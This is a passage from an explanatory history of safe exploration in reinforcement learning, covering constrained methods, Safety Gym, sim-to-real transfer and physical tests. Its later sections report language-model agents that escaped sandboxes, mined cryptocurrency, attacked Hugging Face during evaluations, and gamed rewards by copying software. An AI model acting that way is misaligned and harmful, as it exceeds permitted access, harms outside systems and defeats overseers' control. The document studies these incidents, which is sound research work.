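In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley defined safety differently, by whether the learner can get back to where it started. This definition required no list of failure states or reward threshold. A novice practising with a model helicopter stays low enough to land safely by switching it off, and a sensible skier avoids a valley with no lift. Exploration algorithms took no such precautions because their guarantees assumed ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel wrote that authors present this as "a harmless technical assumption"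 although it rarely holds in practical problems.

Their learner has a belief $\beta$, which assigns a probability to every environment it might be in. At some random time $T$, its owner calls it back. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is *$\delta$-safe* if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\left[P(\text{the learner gets back to } s_0 \mid \pi_o \text{ until time } T, \text{ then } \pi_r)\right] \ge \delta,$$

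where $s_0$ is its starting state. If $\delta$ is 0.98, the learner must always explore in such a way that it has at least a 98% chance of getting home.

Moldovan and Abbeel explain that simpler definitions of safety, which mark individual states or actions as safe, fail because risk builds up with repetition. A robot will probably survive one crossing of a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing each time, but its chance of surviving 100 crossings is only 37%.

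The definition also requires a single return policy that works well across all the environments the learner considers possible. It is not enough for a way back to exist, because the learner may not know which way it is. If one of two doors leads home and the other into a pit, and the robot has no idea which is which, it has only a 50% chance of getting home.

The third mistake is to plan with average probabilities. Suppose a robot can get home only by climbing a step, and it can climb four of the step's five equally likely heights. Its true chance of return is 80%, however often it tries, because the step's height doesn't change. But a model that uses only the average gives each attempt another 80% chance, so a robot that keeps trying appears certain to succeed. Moldovan and Abbeel criticized a related weakness in the method of Hans and colleagues, which relied on the best estimate of what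 an action would do and ignored how uncertain that estimate was.

Unfortunately, deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that can do it quickly for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replaced the exact probability of return with a lower estimate that is easy to compute. They use the average model after all, but subtract a penalty for uncertainty at each step:

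$$\sigma_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\left[\min\left(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\right)\right],$$

where $\bar P$ is the average of $P$ over the belief. For the step of unknown height, the penalty is $-2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = -0.32$. If $v$ is the estimated chance of return, one attempt incurs the penalty, gets the robot home with probability 0.8 and leaves it where it was with probability 0.2, so

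$$v = -0.32 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2\,v,$$

which gives $v = 0.6$. The average model alone would give 1, and the truth is 0.8. The estimate exaggerates the danger by a factor of two but never understates it. In one of their tests, with exactly this 80% chance of return, the learner did refuse to take the risk until they lowered $\delta$ to 0.6.

After each step, the program computes the best return policy under this estimate. It then looks for the policy that explores most while keeping the estimated chance of return above $\delta$. This second problem is a constrained MDP, so linear programming can solve it. The program can use almost any existing rule for rewarding exploration.

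### A rover in a crater

Moldovan and Abbeel first tried this on small simulated landscapes where the learner could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. A standard explorer that sought out unknown squares soon jumped into holes it could not leave. The safe explorer went around them, and in randomly generated landscapes it saw more of the map than the standard explorer did.

They then simulated a rover on two square kilometres of Mars, using height measurements from an orbiting camera. They modelled the rover on NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, which could drive about 20 metres in the time a signal took to arrive from Earth. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, which made many of its moves irreversible. Each run lasted 15,000 steps.

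| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The rover with no safety requirement quickly got stuck in a crater. A rover with a 98% safety requirement did just as badly when it relied on the average model. With the proper lower estimate, even the most cautious rover learned more than twice as much as the unconstrained one.

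Singh and colleagues, and later Perkins and Barto, had found that safety restrictions somewhat reduced the learner's final performance. In the Mars rover example, the restrictions helped because a rover stuck in a crater could not be reset. If someone had lifted the unconstrained rover out each time, it might well have covered more ground than the cautious ones. Too much caution still limited learning, since the rover with a 70% safety requirement learned almost five times as much as the one with a 98% requirement. These figures come from a single stretch of terrain, so the exact ratios mean little.

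### Staying close to a trusted controller

Javier García and Fernando Fernández in Madrid wanted safe exploration for tasks with many continuous variables, which methods that tried every action in every state could not handle. Their paper *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012) assumes that the designer has a controller that is safe but far from optimal. It treats unfamiliarity as the risk, so the learner can recognize risk without first failing.

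Their algorithm, PI-SRL, first copies the controller by storing examples of states and the actions it took there. A new state counts as known if it lies within a distance $\theta$ of a stored one. In known states, the learner takes the stored action plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. In unknown states, the original controller takes over until the learner returns to a known state. The learner keeps a changed action only if it led to a better result than expected and the episode scored close to the best so far.

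The owner chooses how much risk to take by setting the noise level $\sigma$. In a simulated parking task, García and Fernández recorded no collisions with $\sigma = 0.0009$, but the learner hardly improved on the original controller. With $\sigma = 0.09$ it found a shorter route and earned the most reward, but collided about 79 times in 500 attempts. With $\sigma = 0.9$ it crashed far more and earned less. They found much the same trade-off in pole balancing, a simulated helicopter and a business simulator in which failure meant bankruptcy.

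PI-SRL was compared with a version of Geibel and Wysotzki's method, which has to fail repeatedly before it can estimate the probability of failure. In the helicopter task, that took about 3,000 episodes. In the business simulator, the company went bankrupt too rarely for the learner to estimate the risk. Another method, the winner of a 2009 helicopter competition, earned slightly more total reward than PI-SRL with high noise but crashed significantly more often.

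The algorithm's protection also depends on conditions staying the same. When García and Fernández tripled the random error in the car's steering, a stored policy that had been free of collisions repeatedly hit the wall, even without exploration noise. They accepted that a learner that goes beyond its original controller cannot avoid every accident. One reason is that the known region may border a failure region, in which case the first step across that border leads to failure.

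### Which methods ran on hardware

All these researchers had dangerous or expensive machines in mind, but only the Stanford group put its method to work on one:

| Method | Where its designers tried it |
|---|---|
| Learning from a pilot (Abbeel and Ng) | Proofs in 2005, and a project that flew real helicopters |
| Safety function and backup policy (Hans and colleagues) | Simulated gas turbine |
| Guaranteed chance of return (Moldovan and Abbeel) | Simulated landscapes, including Mars |
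| Noise around a trusted controller (García and Fernández) | Four simulated tasks |

The Stanford group protected its helicopters by avoiding deliberate exploration. Methods that did let a learner explore were tested only in simulators, where their designers could count failures without real damage. García and Fernández left real environments to future work, as Hans and colleagues had done four years earlier. Real machines thus motivated research on safe exploration well before researchers tested the methods on them.

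### A survey and a definition

By 2015 there was enough work for García and Fernández to survey what they called the subfield of safe reinforcement learning. They noted that it had no established way to classify its methods, and proposed one with two branches. The first changes what the learner optimizes, by using the worst case, a measure of risk, a constraint or a criterion borrowed from finance. The second keeps the usual objective and changes how the learner explores, using either outside knowledge or a measure of risk.

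Most methods in the first branch aimed at a safe final policy and were, in the survey's words, "not interested in obtaining a safe exploration during the learning process". Counting every paper on risk in RL as work on safety during learning therefore overstates how early and how much attention the subject received.

The boundary between the two branches isn't sharp, since changing a learner's objective also changes how it explores. García and Fernández put Moldovan and Abbeel's method in the first branch because it imposes a constraint, although its whole purpose is to control exploration. They put Hans and colleagues' method in the second, among learners that ask a teacher for help, and count the backup policy as the teacher.

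Much of the work in the second branch was not intended to solve a safety problem. John McCarthy had proposed in 1959 that a program could learn from outside advice, and researchers later used advice mainly to speed up learning. In one approach, a person watches a physical robot and presses a button on a wireless joystick to punish it, then steers it to a suitable place to continue. Barto and his colleague Michael Rosenstein blended a teacher's action with the learner's own, much as the robot of 1993 had blended two safe navigation rules. García and Fernández included such methods because they suit risky tasks.

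The survey's main comparison table roughly shows how the subject grew. Of its 30 entries, dated by the earliest paper listed for each, four are from before 2000, eight from 2000 to 2004, eight from 2005 to 2009, and ten from 2010 to 2013. The table leaves out several early papers that dealt directly with safety during learning, including those by Singh and colleagues, Schneider, and Perkins and Barto. It therefore understates how much work was done in the 1990s, and the omissions suggest that some of the early work was no longer widely known.

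García and Fernández also found that researchers defined risk in so many ways that it was hard to design a common benchmark. A method that avoids variable returns and one that avoids unfamiliar states will produce different "safe" policies for the same robot. Most of the methods had worked only on problems with a small set of actions, and few could handle the continuous movements of a real machine.

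They still argued that robots would need such methods because, as roboticists had said in the 1990s, what a program learns in a simulator often fails on the real robot. A robot that has to learn on its own hardware would last longer if it explored more safely.

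## Safety research carried out in simulators, 2013 to 2026

In 2013 researchers at DeepMind combined Q-learning with a deep neural network and trained it to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. Their work led to much more research on *deep RL*, in which a large neural network replaces a table of estimates. Atari games suited this research because the score can serve as the reward and a lost game can simply be restarted. The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2012, gave researchers a shared collection of these games. MuJoCo, a physics simulator from the same year, let them do similar work with simulated robots.

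In 2016 OpenAI put Atari games, simulated robots and classic control problems such as the cart and pole behind a single interface called Gym. An algorithm mainly needs `reset`, which starts an episode, and `step`, which carries out an action and returns the new observation, the reward, a flag that marks the end of the episode, and an item for any other information. An algorithm that worked with one task could therefore run on many others, which made algorithms easy to compare.

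The OpenAI Gym interface has a reset function but no separate output for damage. Each step returns an observation, a reward, a flag marking the end of the episode, and a dictionary for any other information. When Ray and colleagues reported safety costs in 2019, they kept these four outputs and put the costs in the dictionary.

### Simulated exploration as a remedy

In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed safe exploration as one of five problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately. It contrasted Atari games, where the worst outcome is a lower score or some damage from an enemy, with helicopters that can hit the ground and industrial controllers that can cause serious accidents. Epsilon-greedy does nothing to avoid such dangers, and neither does R-max, which treats every unexplored action as promising.

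Some newer methods follow a single exploratory plan for many steps, and the paper warns that these could do even more harm than random actions. A robot that moves at random in the middle of a room will probably stay near the middle, while one that heads steadily for unexplored areas will soon reach hazards such as stairs. Yet a learner often needs very little knowledge to avoid the worst risks, and it can sometimes get that knowledge safely, as a person can learn about tigers from a book.

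Engineers often programmed precautions by hand, for instance by making a helicopter climb whenever it got too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance, which is unlikely for a program that runs a power grid.

The paper suggests six general remedies. Several resemble methods from earlier decades, such as risk-sensitive criteria, demonstrations and a trusted policy that can recover from mistakes. Another is to ask a person before any doubtful action, but a learner may take too many actions for a person to check. At five seconds per action, a person working eight hours every day would need nearly five years to check a run of 10 million steps.

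The paper also proposes simulated exploration, in which a learner finds out about dangers in a simulator and then explores more conservatively in the real world. Some real exploration will probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. The paper calls for a set of toy environments with many kinds of pitfall, in which researchers could test whether a learner can foresee a catastrophe.

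### Constrained policy optimisation and Safety Gym

In 2017 Joshua Achiam, Pieter Abbeel and two colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which applies constrained MDPs to neural networks. They built it on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a method that limits how much each update can change the policy. If $\Delta$ is the change in the network's weights, each CPO update approximately solves

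$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c + b^\top \Delta \le d \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta.$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the rates at which the return and the cost change with the weights, $J_c$ is the current policy's expected cost, and $d$ is the limit on that cost. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly a change in the weights affects the policy's behaviour, and $\delta$ limits that effect. The aim is for every policy during training, including the early ones, to stay within the cost limit.

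Suppose the policy has a single weight, its cost is 23 and the limit is 25. The learner estimates that raising the weight by 0.1 would add 2 to the return and 4 to the cost. TRPO would make the whole change. CPO would raise the weight by only 0.05, which brings the estimated cost to exactly 25. If that change actually adds 3 to the cost instead of 2, the new policy's cost is 26, which is above the limit. CPO's protection therefore depends on estimates from a limited number of trials.

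Safety Gym gave researchers a common test for such methods. Ray and colleagues built it with three simulated robots: a simple one that slides and turns, a wheeled car, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding things such as marked areas, fragile vases and moving objects. Eighteen environments have hazards, at two levels of difficulty, and nine have none. The layout changes in every episode, so a robot can't just memorise a safe route.

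Ray and colleagues argued that costs should be separate from the reward, and that safety should be defined as keeping costs below a limit. They preferred this to Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that a learner always be able to return to states it has left, which also forbids useful irreversible actions. Critics of constrained RL objected that somebody still has to specify the costs, and that the learner could be unsafe if they left something out. Ray and colleagues replied that a program could learn costs from human judgements, as others had done with rewards. They also expected a cost for something like hitting a person to carry over from one task to another more easily than a reward.

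Mistakes have few consequences for the robot in these environments. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, whatever the robot touches, and the marked areas don't physically affect it. Doggo's body was designed to stay upright when it moves at random, unlike Leo, which fell when it did so.

Ray and colleagues counted each step with an unsafe contact and set the limit at an average of 25 such steps per episode. They trained the two simpler robots for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. A learner that exactly met the limit throughout training would spend 250,000 steps in unsafe contact, or 2.5 million with Doggo. Those totals are acceptable for comparing algorithms, but few owners would accept them from a physical robot among people.

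Besides CPO, Ray and colleagues tested a simpler method in which the penalty for unsafe contact adjusts itself. The learner maximizes

$$J_r - \lambda\,(J_c - d),$$

where $J_r$ is the return and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. After each update the algorithm adds a small multiple of $J_c - d$ to $\lambda$, without letting it fall below zero. If the multiple is 0.01, a cost of 65 raises the penalty by 0.4, and a cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. This *Lagrangian* method saves the designer from having to guess the right penalty, but a penalty that starts too low rises only after the learner has exceeded the limit.

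They added the adjustable penalty to TRPO and to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another popular algorithm. These are the averages over all 18 environments, with PPO without a constraint as the standard:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit at the end | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with adjustable penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
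| TRPO with adjustable penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The adjustable penalty nearly always brought the cost down to the limit, but it lost two-thirds or more of the return. With Doggo, the two versions earned about 0% and 5% of PPO's return, so their robots stayed safe mostly by achieving very little. CPO earned much more but exceeded the limit in almost every environment, which contradicted the 2017 results. Ray and colleagues blamed errors in CPO's approximations and thought their environments were harder than the earlier ones. They left out a component of the original method that predicts failures and ran each test only three times, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to CPO.

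They also noted that none of the five algorithms keeps a memory of past experience or a model of the environment, so each has to keep having accidents to keep learning from them. They recommended more work on learners with a memory or a model.

### From the simulator to the robot

Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world, because people and very complex systems would be too hard to simulate. This seems to have happened only to a small extent in robotics. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) still described the best RL agents as confined to simulators because they need so much potentially unsafe practice. Working robots are still usually developed the way Liu describes, by training in varied simulations and then transferring the result to the real robot.

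In such training, if $\xi$ stands for settings such as friction, weight and motor delay, the learner looks for

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\pi, \xi)\right],$$

where $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under those settings and $p$ is the range of settings the engineers have chosen.

Because this objective is an average over many simulated robots, it can hide a danger to the real one. Suppose a policy never falls on 98% of the simulated robots but always falls on the other 2%, which have slippery feet. It falls in 2% of simulated runs. But the physical robot is a single machine, so if its feet are slippery, it will fall every time. Moldovan and Abbeel's robot faced the same problem with a step of unknown height, where trying again did not improve its chances. If the physical robot's feet are more slippery than any in the simulator, the 2% figure may be useless for predicting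 whether it will fall.

A policy that has stopped learning can't adjust when a bearing wears out or the robot moves to a different floor. This is one reason As and colleagues give for learning on the real system, where a learner can close the gap between simulator and reality and keep adapting. But when learning resumes on the robot, exploration resumes too. Transfer from simulation therefore protects the robot during the millions of training steps run in software, but not during the physical trials that remain.

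A designer can make the gap part of the calculation, as Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) do in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. If $\mu_0$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state and $f$ is what really happens, they assume that

$$|f(s,a) - \mu_0(s,a)| \le u(s,a)$$

for some known bound $u$. A starting policy then has to be safe for every system within the bound. Suppose a simulated car slides 20 centimetres in a bend and the prediction could be wrong by 15. The car should stay at least 35 centimetres away from any obstacle. If data from the real car later reduce the possible error to 3 centimetres, 23 centimetres are enough, and the car can take a shorter route.

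### Learning on a real race car

A few methods had already learned safely on real systems. The ActSafe paper, by As and colleagues, cites several but explains that these methods keep track of a set of safe policies, which is practical only for policies with a few adjustable numbers, such as the settings of a simple industrial controller. ActSafe was meant to extend this kind of safety guarantee to larger policies.

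ActSafe keeps a collection $\mathcal{Q}$ of models that all fit the data so far. In its first phase it chooses the policy that will teach it most, among those that are safe under every model in the collection:

$$\max_{\pi}\, \max_{f \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\left[\sum_t \lVert \sigma(s_t,a_t) \rVert\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f' \in \mathcal{Q}} J_c(\pi, f') \le d,$$

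where $\sigma$ measures how uncertain the models' predictions are. Unlike Schneider's learner of 1996, ActSafe combines caution with probing, and its new data can show that further policies are safe. In a second phase, it uses what it has learned to earn reward.

In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety penalties. A version that relied on its average model incurred penalties but reached a higher reward. As and colleagues also tested a neural-network version that used camera images from Safety Gym. It broke the safety limits much less than the other methods they tried. However, they considered it impractical to guarantee safety with an untrained network, so they first let it collect data for 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe contact. This was less than 5% of all the data, but at 30 steps a second it would take almost two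 hours, far longer than Leo's gearboxes could withstand.

Wendl and colleagues start instead from an existing policy that is safe but slow. Their method, SOOPER, lets the learner take its own action only if

$$\sum_{\tau<t} \gamma^\tau c_\tau + \gamma^t\, \hat Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

The first term is the discounted cost so far. The second is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the learner takes this action and then hands control to the safe policy. Suppose the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 6. The learner may take an action with an estimated further cost of 3, but if the estimate is 5, the safe policy takes over. The backup policy of Hans and colleagues worked similarly.

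SOOPER also builds a model of the real system and practises in it, so it can try dangerous moves without hitting anything. Whenever the safe policy would have to take over, the practice run ends and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would have collected from there. The learner therefore learns to avoid these takeovers when it can collect more reward on its own.

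Wendl and colleagues first compared SOOPER with three other methods in simulation, where only SOOPER kept within the cost limit on every task. They then used it to train a physical remote-controlled race car, which had to get past three tyres to a goal and chose an action 60 times a second. The car's starting policy came from a simulator. In five runs with different random seeds, the car ended up earning roughly twice as much reward as the starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout learning. Ten years earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had proposed a similar approach of exploring the dangers in simulation first and then exploring cautiously.

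The car is also fairly easy to protect. Each episode is short and ends with a reset, and Wendl and colleagues name learning without resets as an unsolved problem. Their proof assumes that the starting policy is safe and that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. It limits only the expected cost of an episode, so the car could still touch a tyre. The experiment shows that safe exploration can work on hardware, but one small car is weak evidence that the field as a whole has moved beyond simulators.

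### Language-model agents on real computers

Training moved closer to the real world with language-model agents, which are programs that write commands for a computer, read the results and decide what to do next. In RL training, an episode is one task, such as repairing software, and the reward often depends on whether the software then passes its tests. The model explores by choosing its words partly at random, so repeated attempts at a task differ, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

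The agent works in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by the team that trained the ROME agent on Alibaba's cloud, describes a system that can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. The system uses the same `reset` and `step` commands as Gym. If an agent damages its files, the damage should stay inside its sandbox, and a reset removes it.

A sandbox resembles a simulator in these ways, but the commands in it run on a real computer. A simulated robot can't physically injure anyone, however badly its designers set up the simulator, whereas an agent's commands stay harmless only as long as the barriers around the sandbox hold. Even rare mistakes matter at this scale. If 20,000 sandboxes each run 50 commands per round, and one command in a million is harmful, each round will produce one harmful command on average.

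During training, the ROME team's agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. None of its tasks had asked for or required this. The team was first alerted by a firewall, which detected the training servers trying to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the violations recurred in several training runs, at times that matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the agent's logs showed it starting the actions itself.

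The logs are good evidence that the agent did these things, but weaker evidence of why. The team describes the actions as side effects of tool use under RL. Matching alerts to episodes can't show whether training had made such actions more likely or whether the model would have tried them anyway.

The incident also illustrates two older warnings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had said that exploration with a consistent plan could do more harm than random actions, and a language model can carry out a long series of sensible steps towards something nobody wanted. Critics of constrained RL had worried that designers would leave some harms out of the constraints. Safety Gym's simulator reports every unsafe contact, but the ROME team first learned of the problem from a firewall, having seen no sign of it in the training curves. Afterwards, the team wrote training tasks with hidden security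 traps and added example solutions that avoided them.

### Incidents in tests and in training

In 2026, agents from at least three companies broke into real outside systems during safety evaluations. Evaluations measure what a model can do without changing it, so these break-ins don't count as failures of safety during learning, though one was linked to earlier events in training.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, which were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to find out how the test was scored.

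OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces similar behaviour back to RL training in May and June, when agents got round restrictions on communicating with each other and using the internet. During a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this behaviour. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software, exploited a flaw to copy the original and received a high reward. The reward measured only success, so training did not favour recreating the software over copying it.

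OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to what happened in July. METR did not investigate the training incidents, so the account of them relies on OpenAI's own analysis. Persistence also contributed, because some agents tried riskier and riskier methods instead of giving up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the attack, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

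People had noticed some of this in time to act. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

Anthropic reported in September that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents across seven evaluation runs. An outside partner had built all the evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from RL training, and found no other case as severe. This offers some reassurance about training, although an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

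In the most serious case, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic's researchers later reran parts of the transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated reconstruction, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true in the reconstruction.

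Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reported. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI delayed its largest RL training runs and tightened the isolation of its sandboxes. The Stack later quoted OpenAI as saying its largest planned run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards.

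## How much of the delay simulation explains

The length of the delay depends on what counts as the start of modern RL and as the first work on safety during learning. Barto, Sutton and Brouwer used the name in the title of a 1981 paper on a "reinforcement learning associative memory". The pole balancer followed in 1983 and Q-learning in 1989. The delay could end with Singh and colleagues' warning about catastrophic exploration, Heger's worst-case criterion, Schneider's cautious planner, or Hans and colleagues' definition of safe exploration. The table gives the gaps in years.

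| Start | Singh, 1993 | Heger, 1994 | Schneider, 1996 | Hans, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name in use, 1981 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 27 |
| Pole balancer, 1983 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 25 |
| Q-learning, 1989 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 19 |

The delay starts in 1981 if a field begins when it gets a name, although an associative memory controls nothing that could crash. It starts in 1983 if we count from the first modern learner that repeatedly failed at a physical task, even a simulated one. It starts in 1989 if researchers needed a general learning method before they could ask how to make it safe.

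The end date of the delay also depends on what counts as addressing the problem. The delay ended in 1993 if a warning with a partial remedy is enough, and in 1994 if work on the risks of the finished policy counts. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists Heger's paper among the early work on safe RL, although Heger's learner had to experience each kind of accident before it could avoid it. The delay ended in 1996 if the learner must try to avoid failure from its first run, and in 2008 if the problem must have its present name.

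The fairest comparison is probably between the 1983 paper and Singh and colleagues' 1993 warning, since both papers are about learning to control a machine and Barto helped write both. Ten years is not obviously a long delay, given that Watkins and Dayan published the full proof that Q-learning works only in 1992. If a warning without a new method is enough, the delay ends in 1990, when Grefenstette and colleagues gave danger as a reason for training in a simulator. Of the 25 years between 1983 and 2008, the problem took the last 15, after Singh and colleagues' paper, to get a name and a definition.

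### What each explanation predicts

At least seven explanations are possible, and several could be true at once. They lead to different predictions about who worked on safety and when.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Failures in simulators cost nothing | Researchers with physical learners study safety early, and the rest wait until they leave the simulator |
| The theory assumed unlimited retries | Safety work begins when somebody drops that assumption |
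| Researchers treated danger as one more negative reward | People who know about a danger set a penalty for it and stop there |
| Learning took too many trials | Researchers avoid dangerous machines, and those with robots try to reduce the number of trials first |
| Control engineers worked on safety in other journals | The methods already exist, and RL researchers borrow them later |
| The field was small | Many topics develop slowly, including safety |
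| The work existed under other names | Early papers about harm turn up that later surveys missed |

### Where the learner ran and what it was for

The cases fit better when sorted by how serious a failure would be in the intended use than by whether the learner ran in software or in the real world. If simulators were the cause of the delay, where the learner ran should matter most.

| | Failure would be cheap | Failure would be expensive or deadly |
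|---|---|---|
| Learner in a simulator | Pole balancer, elevators: no work on safety during learning | Missile evasion, chemical plant, gas turbine: danger shaped the research |
| Learner in the real world | Liverpool trolley, OBELIX, juggling robot: failures were routine | Newborns, X-15, Stanford helicopters: precautions from early on |

The two columns differ more than the two rows. Most of the researchers who designed learners to handle risk between 1993 and 2012 tested them in simulators, so working in a simulator didn't stop people from thinking about damage. The main exceptions were Abbeel and Ng's helicopters and Millán's indoor robot.

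Simulation does not fully explain the delay. Millán wrote about safe learning even though the robot could bump into walls without much harm. Sutton, Barto and Williams wrote in 1991 about a walking robot that should avoid damaging itself, but they did not discuss damage while it learned. The prospect of a dangerous use in the distant future may not have been enough to change what researchers studied.

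The employers of the early safety researchers also support the simulation explanation. Neuneier and Mihatsch worked at Siemens, as did researchers on the gas turbine project ten years later, and Grefenstette's group worked for the US Navy. García and Fernández also describe a constrained RL system, reported by Abe and colleagues in 2010, that helped the New York State tax department collect taxes. Its constraints came from the law, the department's business rules and its limited resources. An organisation that intends to use a learner must respect such limits, whereas a researcher who made up the task can leave them out. But university researchers, including Barto, wrote some of the earliest papers, so people did not need an employer with machinery to work on safety.

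Gerald Tesauro's work shows what a change of stakes can do. In 1995 Tesauro recommended simulated tasks for their speed and data, without mentioning damage. Tesauro and colleagues at IBM later adapted the backgammon method for Watson, the program that won an exhibition match of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The learner had to decide how much to bet on a question, and it trained on millions of simulated games. If $p$ is the chance of a right answer, $S$ is Watson's score and $v$ is the estimated chance of winning the match, a bet $b$ is worth

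$$q(b) = p\,v(S+b) + (1-p)\,v(S-b),$$

with the other players' scores held fixed. According to the second edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook, the team found that always choosing the bet with the highest value carried "a frightening amount of risk". They subtracted a small fraction of the standard deviation from each bet's value and ruled out bets that would leave Watson too weak after a wrong answer.

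Suppose $p$, Watson's chance of answering correctly, is 0.8. A large bet gives Watson a 92% chance of winning the match after a right answer and 30% after a wrong one, while a small bet gives 80% and 70%. The large bet looks better on average, at 79.6% against 78%, but its standard deviation is 24.8 points against 4. When the team subtracts a tenth of the standard deviation from each average, the large bet falls to 77.1% and the small bet to 77.6%, so Watson makes the small bet. This adjustment concerns the safety of the finished policy rather than safety during learning. All the learning happened in simulation, but the team still took care over risk because Watson would play for real.

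### Retries, rewards and the number of trials

The assumption of unlimited retries explains less of the delay than it might seem to. Singh and colleagues, and later Perkins and Barto, kept the ordinary theory and gave the learner a restricted set of actions. A convergence proof can apply to harmless actions as well as dangerous ones, so the theory did not prevent this.

The theory did make the assumption easy to overlook, until some theorists spelled it out. García and Fernández cite Ryabko and Hutter, who call an environment *recoverable* if the learner can still achieve the best policy after any finite series of wrong actions. They call it *value-stable* if, after any $k$ actions, the learner can return to the best level of reward in a number of steps that grows more slowly than $k$. If the return took $\sqrt{k}$ steps, a learner could make up for 10,000 bad moves in 100 steps, but a crashed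 helicopter cannot return. Moldovan and Abbeel based their definition of safety on this objection in 2012, but other researchers had by then been working on safe learning for nearly twenty years.

The habit of treating danger as a negative reward explains better than simulation why people who knew about the danger still did not study safety during learning. In a 2009 RL competition, entrants controlled a simulated helicopter, and a crash brought a very large negative reward. García and Fernández note that the winner must have reduced crashes, since the entrant with the highest total reward won. But the organisers judged performance after the learning phase, so entrants had no reason to avoid crashing during it.

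In a simulator, this treatment can be complete, because a simulated crash has only the consequences its designer programs. On a physical machine, a crash also stops the flow of data and may end the project. Simulation and the reward habit therefore supported each other, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to the delay.

The number of trials that learning required mattered at least as much. In a 2019 article for *AI Magazine*, Barto recalled that RL had a reputation for being very slow, which it deserved, at least compared with learning from labelled examples. Suppose each failure on some machine costs $1,000 to repair. The 70 failures of the 1983 learner would cost $70,000, and the 8,000 failures of Anderson's network would cost $8 million. Even if a safety method prevented nine in ten of the network's failures, the machine's owner would still owe $800,000. The owner would need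 a learner that required far fewer trials, which would probably also fail less. Consistent with this, roboticists in the 1990s built in reflexes and other knowledge mainly to save time.

Another possible reason is that the early remedies did not work very well. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested Heger's worst-case method in 2003 on a cliff task with random outcomes and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Gaskett proposed a compromise that values the next state by

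$$(1-\beta)\max_b Q(s',b) + \beta \min_b Q(s',b).$$

If the best next action is worth 10, the worst is worth −100 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the next state counts as −45. At that setting the learner was about as pessimistic as Heger's, but it sometimes reached the goal, and Heger's did not. Researchers in the 1990s who wanted good results had little reason to choose a method that might never reach its goal.

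### Other journals and other names

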